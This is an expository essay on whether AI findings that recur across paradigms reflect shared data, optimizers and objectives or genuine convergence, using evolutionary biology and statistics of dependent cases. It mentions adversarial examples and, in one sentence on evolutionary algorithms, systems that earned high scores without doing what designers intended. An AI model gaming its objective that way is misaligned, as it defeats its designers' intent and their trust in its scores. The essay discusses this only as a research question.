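# Shared data, optimizers and objectives as confounds when an AI finding survives a change of paradigm

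## Lineage and convergence as explanations of a surviving finding

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has gone through several paradigms, or dominant ways of building systems. Supervised image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures, led the field in the early 2010s. Programs that learn to play games from reward became prominent later, as did language models, which learn from large amounts of text. Researchers lose interest in much of what they discovered about one paradigm when the next arrives, but some findings reappear. A finding here is a general claim about how AI systems behave or fail, supported by experiments on at least one kind of system. It survives a change of paradigm when researchers observe it again in systems from the later paradigm.

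A finding that survives a change of paradigm has two broad explanations, lineage and convergence. Under lineage, the finding recurs because the builders of later systems copied some factor from earlier ones, such as the training data or the training method. Under convergence, it recurs because systems that did not copy the relevant factor meet the same demand and arrive at the same result. A list of recurrences fits either explanation, but the two lead to different expectations about future systems.

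### Steinhardt's argument that findings carry over

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that empirical findings about neural networks often generalize far, even across qualitative changes in what the networks can do. He had argued earlier that new abilities emerge in ways that make current trends a poor guide to the future, but he saw no contradiction. Findings can still carry over when trends break, though researchers have to work out which generalization is right and what might stop it from holding.

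Steinhardt's first example was adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Researchers discovered them in 2013, a year after AlexNet, the image classifier that arguably began modern deep learning. Steinhardt counted at least two qualitative changes since then, pretraining and few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples), and adversarial examples had survived both. As far as he knew, they affected every neural network, and the main partial remedy, training on such inputs, was the same in every architecture and domain.

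The second example was data efficiency. From about 2016, papers showed that a network already trained on one body of data needed fewer examples to learn a new task than a network starting from random values, and that more and better earlier data widened the gap. Taken to its extreme, the pattern implied that a network with enough earlier data could learn from very few examples, as networks did by 2022. Steinhardt's evidence came from images and language, but he was willing to bet that the pattern would hold in almost any domain and would continue after models gained a new ability such as long-term planning.

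The third, out-of-distribution behaviour, is what a network does in situations unlike those it trained on. Steinhardt called this one fuzzier, and more a prediction about the future than evidence about the past. On a scale from 0 (completely random) to 10 (exactly as intended), he put neural networks at about 8 if the training data are reasonably diverse and accuracy on them is high, something like 97% on a two-way choice. He meant that the network's mistakes come from a small range of plausible ones, not that it will usually be right. For example, a model that has seen only American streets will mishandle a French sign by ignoring the text or by treating it as the most similar-looking American sign.

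Since deep learning is young, Steinhardt also turned to biology. In the mid-twentieth century the phage group, made up of founders of molecular biology, chose to study viruses that attack bacteria, though some colleagues doubted that such simple things could teach them much about complex organisms. Among other things, this work led to restriction enzymes, on which genetic engineering depends. Jacques Monod later worked out how genes regulate one another by studying the bacterium *E. coli*, and his findings also carried over to larger organisms.

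Steinhardt raised an objection to his own argument, which is that all living things share ancestry and neural networks may not. He replied that this understates how unobvious the phage group's choice was, since findings generalize because of some mechanism, and that mechanism often looks obvious only in hindsight. He added that shared ancestry does not guarantee that a finding will hold. Gene regulation works somewhat differently in bacteria and humans, and some bacteria and viruses have circular genomes, yet most of the essential findings hold for both single-celled organisms and organisms with thirty trillion cells.

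One reader put the objection differently, arguing that the phage group knew what to look for in bacteria because it already knew a good deal about humans. Alien scientists who had only *E. coli* to study might conclude that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by dividing in two.

Steinhardt's replies show that findings can hold in systems very different from those first studied, and that people are bad at seeing why in advance. They don't identify the mechanism, and shared descent is a powerful one. Monod's results on bacteria apply to human cells in large part because both inherited the same basic apparatus for reading genes. The objection also assumes that neural networks have no common ancestry. That is doubtful because, although networks have no genes, the people who build them rarely start from scratch.

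### What one generation of builders can copy from the last

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training is the process that sets them.

The training data are the examples from which the network learns, such as labelled photographs, pages of text or records of games. A network picks up whatever regularities improve its performance on those examples, including ones its builders never noticed.

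The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. For an image classifier, it usually measures the error between the network's answer and the correct label, and for a language model, how badly the model predicted the next piece of text. The objective often captures only part of what designers want.

The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and it is almost always a form of gradient descent. At each step, it computes which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, then moves each one slightly in that direction. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter and η for the step size. Training repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

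Pretraining is a long first phase of training on a broad body of data, typically with the objective of predicting missing or upcoming parts of that data. Later training for particular tasks starts from the parameters that pretraining produced, so it begins with whatever pretraining put into the network, useful or not.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score (the reward) rather than being given the right answer for each case. Training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Much of the training data therefore comes from the system's own behaviour.

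If two paradigms have data, an optimizer or an objective in common, that ingredient is a shared factor, and it is a confound if it could produce the recurrence by itself. Suppose image classifiers and language models turn out to have the same weakness. They learned from different data, but were both trained with gradient descent. If gradient descent alone is enough to cause the weakness, finding it in both is not evidence for or against the claim that capable learners in general have it.

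### How biologists sort similar traits

Evolutionary biologists have faced the same problem for much longer. Two species may resemble each other because they share ancestors or because they evolved in similar circumstances. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut et al., 2026) traces the vocabulary for this distinction to comparative anatomy in the late 1800s.

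Homologous traits, such as the forelimbs of birds and bats, are alike because the species inherited them from a common ancestor that had the trait. Convergent traits are alike although each lineage acquired its own. *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, a review by Allard and Kumar, lists the standard cases: powered flight in birds, mammals and insects; streamlined bodies in aquatic animals; and the camera eye, which focuses an image through a lens, in vertebrates and some invertebrates. Cephalopods such as octopuses and squid have camera eyes. Biologists treat the cephalopod eye and the vertebrate eye as having evolved separately because, as *Developmental Principles* explains, the less complex relatives of each group (molluscs other than cephalopods, and chordates without backbones) have simpler eyes. The common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates presumably had no camera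 eye.

Genetics then complicated the textbook case. *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* describes a small set of regulatory genes, including Pax-6, that help to build eyes in very different animals and can make a fly grow eyes in the wrong places. Most of the genes involved in eye development are older than the split between the group that includes jellyfish and the animals with two-sided bodies. The eyes may have evolved separately, but they did so using genes inherited from a common ancestor.

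In this intermediate case, called parallelism, separate lineages evolve the same trait by reusing developmental genes they inherited. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould distinguished parallelism from convergence by whether the internal mechanisms of development, which he called underlying generators, are homologous. He counted a case as parallelism only if they are.

The threespine stickleback, a small fish, is an unusually clear example of similar environments producing the same change in populations with shared ancestry. Marine sticklebacks have pelvic spines. They colonized freshwater lakes and streams at the end of the last ice age, and *(Non)Parallel developmental mechanisms in vertebrate appendage reduction and loss* reports that over 100 separate freshwater populations have since reduced or lost the pelvic spines and girdle. The genetic cause is largely the same each time. The fish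 lost a stretch of DNA that switches on the gene *pitx1* where the pelvic fin develops. *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution* notes that the deletions differ in size, which is why biologists think they happened independently at the same spot.

Limbs are a harder case. In *Fossils, genes and the evolution of animal limbs* (1997), Shubin, Tabin and Carroll compared how appendages develop in insects and vertebrates, whose lineages split more than 500 million years ago. The appendages are not homologous, because the groups in between lack comparable structures, but related genes lay out all three axes of the limb in both. Either the two lineages recruited similar genes separately, or a common ancestor already used the system to build some other body outgrowth. Shubin and colleagues favoured the second explanation, partly because the gene *Distal-less* and its relatives are active at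 the tips of appendages in six phyla, although hundreds of other regulatory genes could have filled that role. They called the pattern deep homology and extended the idea to eyes and beetle horns in *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty* (2009).

The boundary between parallelism and convergence has never been sharp. Scossa and colleagues ask whether "the same mechanism" means the same mutation, the same gene or the same pathway, and they prefer to treat the cases as a spectrum and call them all "convergent evolution". *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution* (2012) criticizes two attempts at a black-or-white distinction but defends a clarified version of Gould's account that allows for grey areas. For AI, the narrower usage is more helpful, because a single word for every repetition would hide whether a shared ingredient explains it. Parallelism in AI then means that separate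 paradigms face the same demand and meet it with a copied ingredient.

### When a shared ingredient spoils the comparison

Gould thought that if the history of life were rewound and run again, nothing like the present animals would appear. His critics cited convergence as evidence against this. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, examine that evidence and conclude that the critics had grouped together cases of very different evidential worth. A repetition can serve as a natural experiment only if it controls for confounding variables, the most important of which is inherited developmental machinery.

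Their example of a failed control is the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, which have evolved the same set of specialized forms on one isolated island after another. Several authors took this as a direct refutation of Gould. Powell and Mariscal disagree because the lizards began with nearly the same developmental machinery, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the habitats from that of the shared starting point. They use "Gouldian repetition" for cases where selection works on inherited machinery that could easily have been different, and "true convergence" for the rest. Two AI paradigms may likewise look very different in purpose and architecture even though the ingredient that matters has passed from one to the other.

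Two systems can share an ingredient that does not explain their similarity. Pax-6 is at work in the eyes of both flies and humans, but Powell and Mariscal do not conclude from this that eyes are a Gouldian repetition. The gene starts eye development, but experiments that manipulate it indicate that it is not responsible for the particular structures, such as the arrangement of lens and retina, that lead biologists to call two eyes alike. It is therefore a poor candidate for a confound. Two AI systems will likewise always share something, if only the arithmetic they run on, so the question is whether what they share causes the finding.

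The common ingredient may itself be a product of the pressure, a further difficulty that Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026) raise in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*. They modelled evolution as a search for solutions to CX = z, where X lists the activity levels of a set of regulatory genes, z lists the target values of the traits under selection, and the matrix C records how much each gene affects each trait. With few traits and many genes, many values of X solve the equation. As the number of traits approaches the number of genes, the range of solutions narrows until at most one remains.

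Simulations supported this. In one set, Jiang and colleagues let lineages drift apart before selection began. When selection then acted on few traits, the lineages reached the same outcome with different gene settings, but when it acted on many, they ended up with similar settings however far apart they had started. On this account, similar genetic programs behind complex organs need not come from an ancestral organ. Two limits matter for the comparison with AI. Every simulated lineage had the same regulatory genes, so the genes were inherited even if the way of using them was not, and the lineages resembled each other less once the effects of the genes could evolve too. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every common ingredient was inherited, because builders with the same tools available might all choose the same one if the problem is hard enough.

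A finding can also recur by chance, without shared lineage or convergence. Allard and Kumar describe a search for genetic changes common to bats and dolphins, which both navigate by echo. The search found signs of convergence at more than 200 places in the genome. Other researchers then found similar levels of apparent convergence when they grouped the echolocating bats with cows. Random genetic changes produce a background level of coincidental matches, and a loosely stated finding about AI could recur by coincidence too.

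### The test of starting afresh

The biological cases suggest a working test for any factor that two AI paradigms share. The test is whether builders who copied nothing from their predecessors would still encounter the factor. If so, it acts as a pressure, and a finding that depends on it supports convergence. Otherwise, the factor is inherited, and the finding supports lineage.

Some shared factors are easy to classify. Limited data is a pressure, because any learner has a limited amount of experience to learn from, whoever builds it. A particular collection of labelled photographs is inherited, because other builders would have collected different photographs and perhaps thought up different labels. But most factors can be described in more than one way, and whether they count as pressures or as inherited depends on the description.

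| Shared factor | Narrow description, probably inherited | Broad description, plausibly a pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | This web corpus | Regularities of the world, which any large sample would carry |
| Optimizer | One update rule with its customary settings | Some way of improving a system by small steps from feedback |
| Objective | One scoring formula | A measurable stand-in for what the designers want |

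Each row also has intermediate descriptions between its two ends. For example, "text written by people" is broader than one corpus but narrower than the regularities of the world, and builders starting from scratch might or might not rely on it.

In biology, whether a shared trait counts as inherited or convergent depends on how it is described. Shubin and colleagues observe that bird and bat wings evolved separately as wings but were inherited as forelimbs. Both statements are true, and choosing between them makes sense only once the trait in question is specified. For an AI finding, the description of the finding matters as much as the description of the shared factor. Powell and Mariscal contrast blubber with insulation, which is the vaguer trait and, other things equal, the likelier to evolve again in another history of life. The prediction that "organisms will find ways to keep a viable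 temperature" is safe, but it gives almost no information about what the organisms will look like. The claim that AI systems sometimes fail when someone is trying to make them fail is similarly safe and uninformative.

Anyone who wants a finding to count as convergent can abuse this test by describing the factor behind the finding more and more broadly until it passes. The right description is the one that picks out what actually produces the finding, and experiments can help identify it. Just as geneticists disable a gene to see whether a trait still forms, AI researchers can replace one ingredient and hold the others fixed. If a finding persists when a quite different corpus replaces the first, "this web corpus" was too narrow a description of its cause. "Regularities of the world" was too broad if the finding disappears even though the new corpus describes the same world.

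Passing the test also does not establish convergence. Powell and Mariscal argue that a defender of convergence in evolution has to show that the design problem is widespread, that it has few good solutions, and that selection can reach those solutions from different starting points. Anyone who claims that an AI finding is convergent has to show the same things. Builders starting afresh might face the same pressure but respond to it differently, in which case the finding would not be universal even if the pressure were.

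### Why the distinction matters for forecasts

An inherited finding should last only while builders keep copying the factor behind it, whereas a convergent one should last as long as the pressure that leads learners to it. A finding's track record doesn't show which kind it is, because it could have survived three changes of paradigm either through one copied ingredient or because every capable learner arrives at it.

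Lineage can still support a good short-range forecast. Powell and Mariscal argue that the sticklebacks' loss of pelvic armour is a stable outcome as long as one starts with that family of fish and its way of developing. They consider the body forms that mammals have evolved repeatedly over some 55 million years somewhat more stable, and salt tolerance, which evolved separately in bacteria and archaea, two of the deepest branches of life, more stable still. Builders of AI systems have good reasons to keep what works, so a finding that depends on a popular ingredient may well hold for the next system or two. The forecast fails when somebody replaces the ingredient, and one can't predict that failure from the finding's earlier survivals.

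Forecasts from convergence have conditions too. Flowers specialized for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but Powell and Mariscal point out that this regularity holds only where there are beetles. A regularity extends only as far as its most restrictive condition allows. For an AI finding, that condition might be the presence of an adversary, or of designers who can measure only part of what they want, and the finding should weaken where the condition doesn't hold.

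Whether a vulnerability is inherited or convergent also affects how it can be fixed. Steinhardt concluded that any strategy for making future machine learning safe must either solve adversarial examples or work in spite of them. Replacing the responsible part of the system could remove an inherited vulnerability. If the vulnerability is convergent, changing parts will not remove it, and builders have to relieve the pressure that produces it or design around it. A new paradigm that drops a suspected factor provides a direct test, because if the vulnerability still appears, that factor was not necessary for it.

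## What successive AI paradigms kept and what they changed

The case for lineage depends on successive paradigms sharing data, gradient descent and loss functions (the formulas for the error that training reduces). This is true of only some of these factors and only some transitions.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The table below uses the same four components, with the task under "objective" and the learning rule under "optimizer". The architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside the system. For example, a convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, and a transformer computes how much each piece of its input should influence the others. The rows are in rough order of when each kind of system became prominent, though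 several overlapped.

| Kind of system | Source of data | Optimizer | Objective | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written symbolic programs | No training data; experts write their knowledge into the code | None; programmers adjust rules and weights | None in training; a hand-written score guides the search | Explicit rules and search |
| Supervised image classifiers | Photographs that people took and labelled | Gradient descent | Match the human label | Convolutional network |
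| Game-playing reinforcement learners | Self-play, in some cases after human games | Gradient descent | Win the game | Usually a convolutional network, often with search |
| Pretrained language models | Text that people wrote | Gradient descent | Predict missing or upcoming text | Transformer |
| Assistants tuned on human preferences | Pretraining text, then human examples and ratings of the model's answers | Gradient descent | Earn a high predicted human rating | Transformer with pretrained parameters |
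| Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Pretraining text, then the model's own attempts at set problems | Gradient descent | Pass an automatic check | Transformer with pretrained parameters |

### What each transition copied

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the best hand-written chess programs evaluated positions using features that grandmasters had devised, then searched a vast tree of possible moves. Deep Blue, which beat the human world champion in 1997, and Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, had very similar architectures. Neither learned from a training corpus, but experts had built a great deal of human knowledge into both.

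The move to image classifiers changed every column of the table, but in stages. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes an intermediate period when general learning algorithms were common but experts still wrote code to turn raw images or text into features the algorithms could use. From about 2010, deep networks learned the features directly from pixels. People now supplied labelled examples, such as the photographs in ImageNet, instead of the rules they had once written.

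Game-playing systems then borrowed heavily from image classifiers. The first AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games. However, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report that they based its network on the best image-recognition networks of the time and chose the training settings accordingly. The network received the board as a 19 × 19 image. Its optimizer was gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, and it minimized the loss

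l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The search looks ahead from each position and produces move probabilities π, which the network's own probabilities p should match. The last term keeps the parameters θ small. The middle term is the cross-entropy, which is also the usual loss for image classifiers and language models. The target differs across these three paradigms. It is π here, the correct label for a classifier, and the actual next piece of text for a language model.

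Language models kept gradient descent and cross-entropy but replaced the data and, before long, the architecture. They also adopted a practice from computer vision, where researchers had for years pretrained networks on ImageNet before adapting them to other tasks. The cost of labelling had limited the scale of that pretraining. Predicting a hidden or upcoming word needs no labels, so developers could train on far more data. Training without labels had dominated the early days of deep learning, then lost ground to supervised learning for about a decade as labelled collections grew, and it returned with language models.

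Developers of AI assistants start with a pretrained language model's parameters and train the model further on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. Assistants therefore keep a trained network from the previous paradigm, rather than just a method as in earlier transitions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that all models adapted from one base model inherit its flaws.

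Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also starts from the pretrained parameters. The tasks include mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests, so an automatic check can replace the human judge. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that later training stages, often made up of synthetic reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computing power as general pretraining, or more. Human text may account for a shrinking share of the training, but the model still builds on what it learned from that text.

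### Grades of sharing

The narrow and broad descriptions of training data correspond to different degrees of sharing. Two image classifiers trained on ImageNet share a corpus. Two language models whose developers separately collected text from the web share only a kind of human-made material. At the loosest degree, data such as a photograph of a dog and a satellite's temperature readings have in common only that they record the same world.

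An image classifier and a language model fall between the last two grades. Photographs and text are very different kinds of data, but people made both, and the labels on the photographs are words. AlphaGo Zero is further from either than these grades allow for, because its training data was generated from the rules of Go alone.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether closer sharing between models makes their failures more similar, using models built at around the same time. It measured how often every model in a group failed the same person, then divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two models each fail 10% of people, both would fail the same person about 1% of the time by chance, so an actual rate of 3% gives a ratio of 3. Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio across three datasets.

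Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects, and the method of adapting it made a large difference. Failures coincided more when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the pretrained network than when they let the whole network change. Systems that start from the same trained parameters therefore do not necessarily have the same failures. However, the experiment concerns which individuals a model fails, and two models could have the same general weakness while failing different people.

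### Breaks in the record

Three kinds of system are the most useful comparisons for telling inherited similarities from ones that arose independently, because each lacks a factor that most of the others share.

Hand-written programs such as Deep Blue use neither gradient descent nor a training corpus, so many claims about learning cannot be tested on them. This limits their use as a comparison with learned systems.

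Evolutionary algorithms improve by trial, but without gradients. They keep a population of candidate solutions, alter them at random, and retain those that score best. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It uses evolutionary search to find short programs that explain the examples in ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few cases. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public version of the second edition, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle.

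AlexNot changes the optimizer and the architecture, but human influence remains because people designed the puzzles and the pattern-matchers that guide the search. It also still has an objective, which rewards accurate and simple programs. This matters for findings about objectives because evolved systems, too, have achieved high scores without doing what their designers intended.

Self-play is the clearest break from earlier training data. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It still had built-in knowledge of the rules, the scoring system, the board's grid shape and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. Programs for checkers, backgammon and other games had long used self-play, but the earlier ones that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list generally relied on hand-designed features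 or other human help.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a comparison that changed almost only the training data. They trained a second network, with the same architecture and optimizer as AlphaGo Zero, to predict the moves of human experts. They kept the same loss but gave much less weight to predicting the winner. This network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, beat it within the first day of training. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. However, the self-play games used for training improved as AlphaGo Zero did, so the experiment changed the quality of the data as well as their source.

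Some human knowledge nonetheless reappeared. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that professionals use, though it later favored variations that were previously unknown. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, discovered all 12 of the most popular human chess openings and played each one frequently during training.

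Human players and AlphaZero had little in common besides the rules of chess, so the openings they share are good evidence of convergence. But chess favours convergence, because it has exact rules and a clear winner, and there may be few strong ways to begin a game. People have also since found ways to beat strong Go programs trained through self-play, so self-play does not remove every kind of flaw.

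### How well the premise holds

The premise is strongest for gradient descent, which every trained system in the table uses, though the update rule varies. Gradient descent is therefore a possible confound for almost any finding that recurs among them. Adding more neural networks to the list of examples cannot remove this confound. Only systems that do not use gradient descent, such as AlexNot, can do that, and few of them are at the frontier.

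Habit may be part of the reason successive paradigms kept gradient descent. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) discusses capsule networks, a more modular design that underperformed standard networks. It attributes this more to programming tools tailored to the standard approach than to the design itself. Developers starting afresh might still choose gradient descent because it works so well, but the tools and hardware favoured it throughout its long run of success.

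The premise is weaker for data. Most of the trained systems learned from material that people made, but that material changed from labelled photographs to text, and some game-playing systems used none. A finding that appears only in the last three rows of the table could still depend on human-made data, because all three kinds of system began training on text written by people.

Whether the objective stayed the same across paradigms depends largely on how it is described. Classifiers, AlphaGo Zero and language models all use cross-entropy, but their targets differ, and training a system to win a game is very different from training it to please a human judge. In the broadest sense, every trained system is optimized for a score that somebody chose. Anyone who claims that "the objective" explains why a finding recurs therefore has to specify whether they mean the formula, the target or just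 the presence of a score.

### Wide and narrow paradigms

The number of paradigm changes a finding has survived depends on how broadly one defines a paradigm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, defines the current paradigm broadly, by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. Its examples include both large language models and AlphaGo.

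On that definition, the moves from game players to language models, and then to assistants and checkable tasks, all happened within one paradigm. The only clear shift in the table is from hand-written programs to systems that learn. Even that shift is incomplete, since Deep Blue also used large amounts of computation for search.

The wide definition suits Shah and colleagues, who want to plan safety work on the assumption that the current paradigm will continue, and who consider what would follow if it didn't. But a paradigm defined this broadly could continue through changes that matter a great deal to a particular finding. Their own plans are narrower and cover capabilities that foundation models acquire through gradient descent.

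Genewein and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, define the current paradigm more narrowly as large transformers that developers pretrain on human data by reducing prediction error and tune in several stages, and whose parameters then stay fixed. They would count a completely new architecture or optimization procedure as a shift, and they suggest that pretraining by reinforcement learning might be one too. AlphaGo Zero falls outside this definition.

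The definition of "paradigm" affects which findings count as having survived a change of paradigm. Steinhardt counted pretraining and few-shot learning as two qualitative changes that adversarial examples had survived, but neither is a change of paradigm on the wide definition. Listing the factors that changed avoids this dispute. The step from image classifiers to AlphaGo Zero removed human data but kept gradient descent, so it is a strong test of whether a finding depends on human data and a weak test of whether it depends on gradient descent.

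### Attempts to learn without human text

A new paradigm may soon change the source of training data again. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI has relied on human data and that new agents will learn mainly from experience. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* summarizes their history as three eras: simulation, which included AlphaGo; human data, which began with GPT-3; and experience, which began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a system that learned by interacting with proof-checking software. This scheme sorts systems by the source of their data, so it separates AlphaGo from language models, whereas the wide DeepMind definition groups them together.

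Both researchers have since started companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that backs the company, describes the company's aim as learning beyond the limits of human-generated data. Huang and Lin, writing for another backer, go further in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* and say that the planned system will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining.

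Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton admits that his proposed design, OaK, cannot be built yet, according to 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, on the Chinese news site ScienceNet.

If either company succeeds, its systems will test the role of human data much more broadly than a board game can. They may be a poor test of the other shared factors, the optimizer and the objective. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton expects ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop to stop networks from forgetting old skills as they learn new ones. Backpropagation, or "backprop", is the standard way to calculate the gradients for gradient descent. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and in Kahn's description the person training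 the model sets it.

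## How much a repeated finding is worth when its causes are shared

A recurrence is evidence for convergence over lineage if it was more probable under convergence, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. This is an application of the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Elliott Sober has long used to assess arguments about evolution, and which he explains and defends in *Common Ancestry* (2024). Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so the ratio is itself the new odds if the two hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand.

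### A worked example

Suppose a finding might depend on one factor, such as training data written by people. If convergence explains the finding, it appears in any capable system with probability 0.9. If lineage explains it, the probability is 0.9 in systems with the factor and 0.1 in systems without it, where it could still appear by coincidence. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

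| Observation | Probability under convergence | Probability under lineage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten recurrences, factor present every time | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 1 |
| One recurrence, factor absent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 for convergence |
| One failure to recur, factor absent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 for lineage |
| One recurrence, 30% chance that the factor was secretly present | 0.9 | 0.34 | 2.6 to 1 for convergence |
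| One failure to recur, 30% chance that the factor was secretly present | 0.1 | 0.66 | 6.6 to 1 for lineage |

The ten recurrences are good evidence that the finding is not a fluke, and they support a forecast about the next system that contains the factor. But they don't help to decide between lineage and convergence. A single system without the factor helps more with that decision, whether or not the finding recurs in it.

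Researchers often can't be sure that a system lacks a factor. For example, later text can slip into the training data of a vintage model, a language model trained only on text from before a certain date. If there is a 30% chance that the factor was present, the probability of a recurrence under lineage is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the ratio drops from 9 to 0.9/0.34, or about 2.6. A failure to recur is weakened less as evidence, with a ratio of 6.6 to 1, because a hidden factor would have made the failure less likely.

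More recurrences of the same kind may not make up for the evidence lost to possible contamination. If two systems have independent 30% chances of hidden contamination, two recurrences give a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 × 2.6, or 7 to 1. But if their builders used the same data filter, either both are contaminated or neither is. The probability of both recurrences under the lineage explanation is then 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, so the ratio is only 0.81/0.25, or about 3.2. It can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many more systems that depend on the filter are added. Inspecting the filter would be better. If that cut the chance of contamination from 30% to 5%, a single recurrence would give about 6.4 to 1, more than any number of recurrences across these systems could give at 30%.

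The example also assumes that convergence strongly predicts the finding. If convergence predicts it in only about half of capable systems, its failure to appear without the factor is much weaker evidence for lineage, at 1.8 to 1 (0.9/0.5). A recurrence without the factor is also weaker evidence for convergence, at 5 to 1 rather than 9 to 1. All of these figures assume that people report failures as readily as recurrences, which they may not.

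### The effective number of cases

Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of related cases is worth. If n estimates of some quantity are equally precise and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. The reason is that independent errors partly cancel when one averages them, but the part that all the estimates share does not. If each error has variance σ², the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and dividing n by the same amount gives the effective number.

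Five cases with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent cases. Adding more cases with the same correlation ρ never raises the total above 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analyses such limits for information sources in general. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for AI agents that share a base model. Adding agents or varying their prompts cannot remove an error that all of them make.

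The formula makes the strong assumption that all cases are equally correlated. Suppose that four of five cases are exact copies of one another and the fifth is unrelated to them. There are then two effective cases, but the formula gives about 1.5, because the average correlation across the ten pairs is 0.6. The best estimate gives the fifth case as much weight as the other four together. A list of AI paradigms may well look like this, with several kinds of neural network trained on human text and one quite different system.

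Models can also all fail at once more often than their average correlation suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models in its pool failed together on about 3% of questions, in both a mixed set and a hard set. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively. The paper warns that this comparison overstates the gap, but a gap remained with only one model from each provider.

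For AI paradigms, the formula is best used as a warning about how large the problem could be. It applies to estimates of a quantity, whereas a finding about AI is often a yes-or-no claim, and there are far too few paradigms to measure ρ. Even if ρ could be measured, its value would not show what caused it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) notes that models could make the same errors because they learned from similar text, because of the test questions, or because the answer key is wrong.

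### Galton, Felsenstein and the climate modellers

In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and family customs across several hundred societies, and argued from it that certain customs go together for functional reasons. Francis Galton, who was in the audience, asked how many of the societies were independent cases. Neighbouring peoples borrow customs, and peoples with common ancestors inherit them, so one historical event could be counted many times. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

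One response was to choose the cases more carefully. George Murdock sorted some 1,200 peoples into about 200 groups of closely related cultures, and he and Douglas White used these groups to choose a standard sample of 186 cultures. This reduces the double counting. But it also discards a lot of data, and cultures from different groups may still have influenced each other.

In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), the biologist Joseph Felsenstein offered a way to keep more of the data. He imagined 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. Suppose the ancestors of the two groups happened to differ in both brain size and body size. A plot of all 40 species would then show a strong relationship between the two traits, even if there were none within either group, because the points would mostly reflect one difference between two ancestors.

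Felsenstein's remedy was to compare the two branches at each fork in the evolutionary tree. Whatever happened before a fork affected both branches, so it drops out of the difference between them. He then scaled each difference to allow for how long the branches had been diverging. A tree of n species yields n − 1 such contrasts, which are statistically independent if the tree is right and the traits changed in the random way he assumed.

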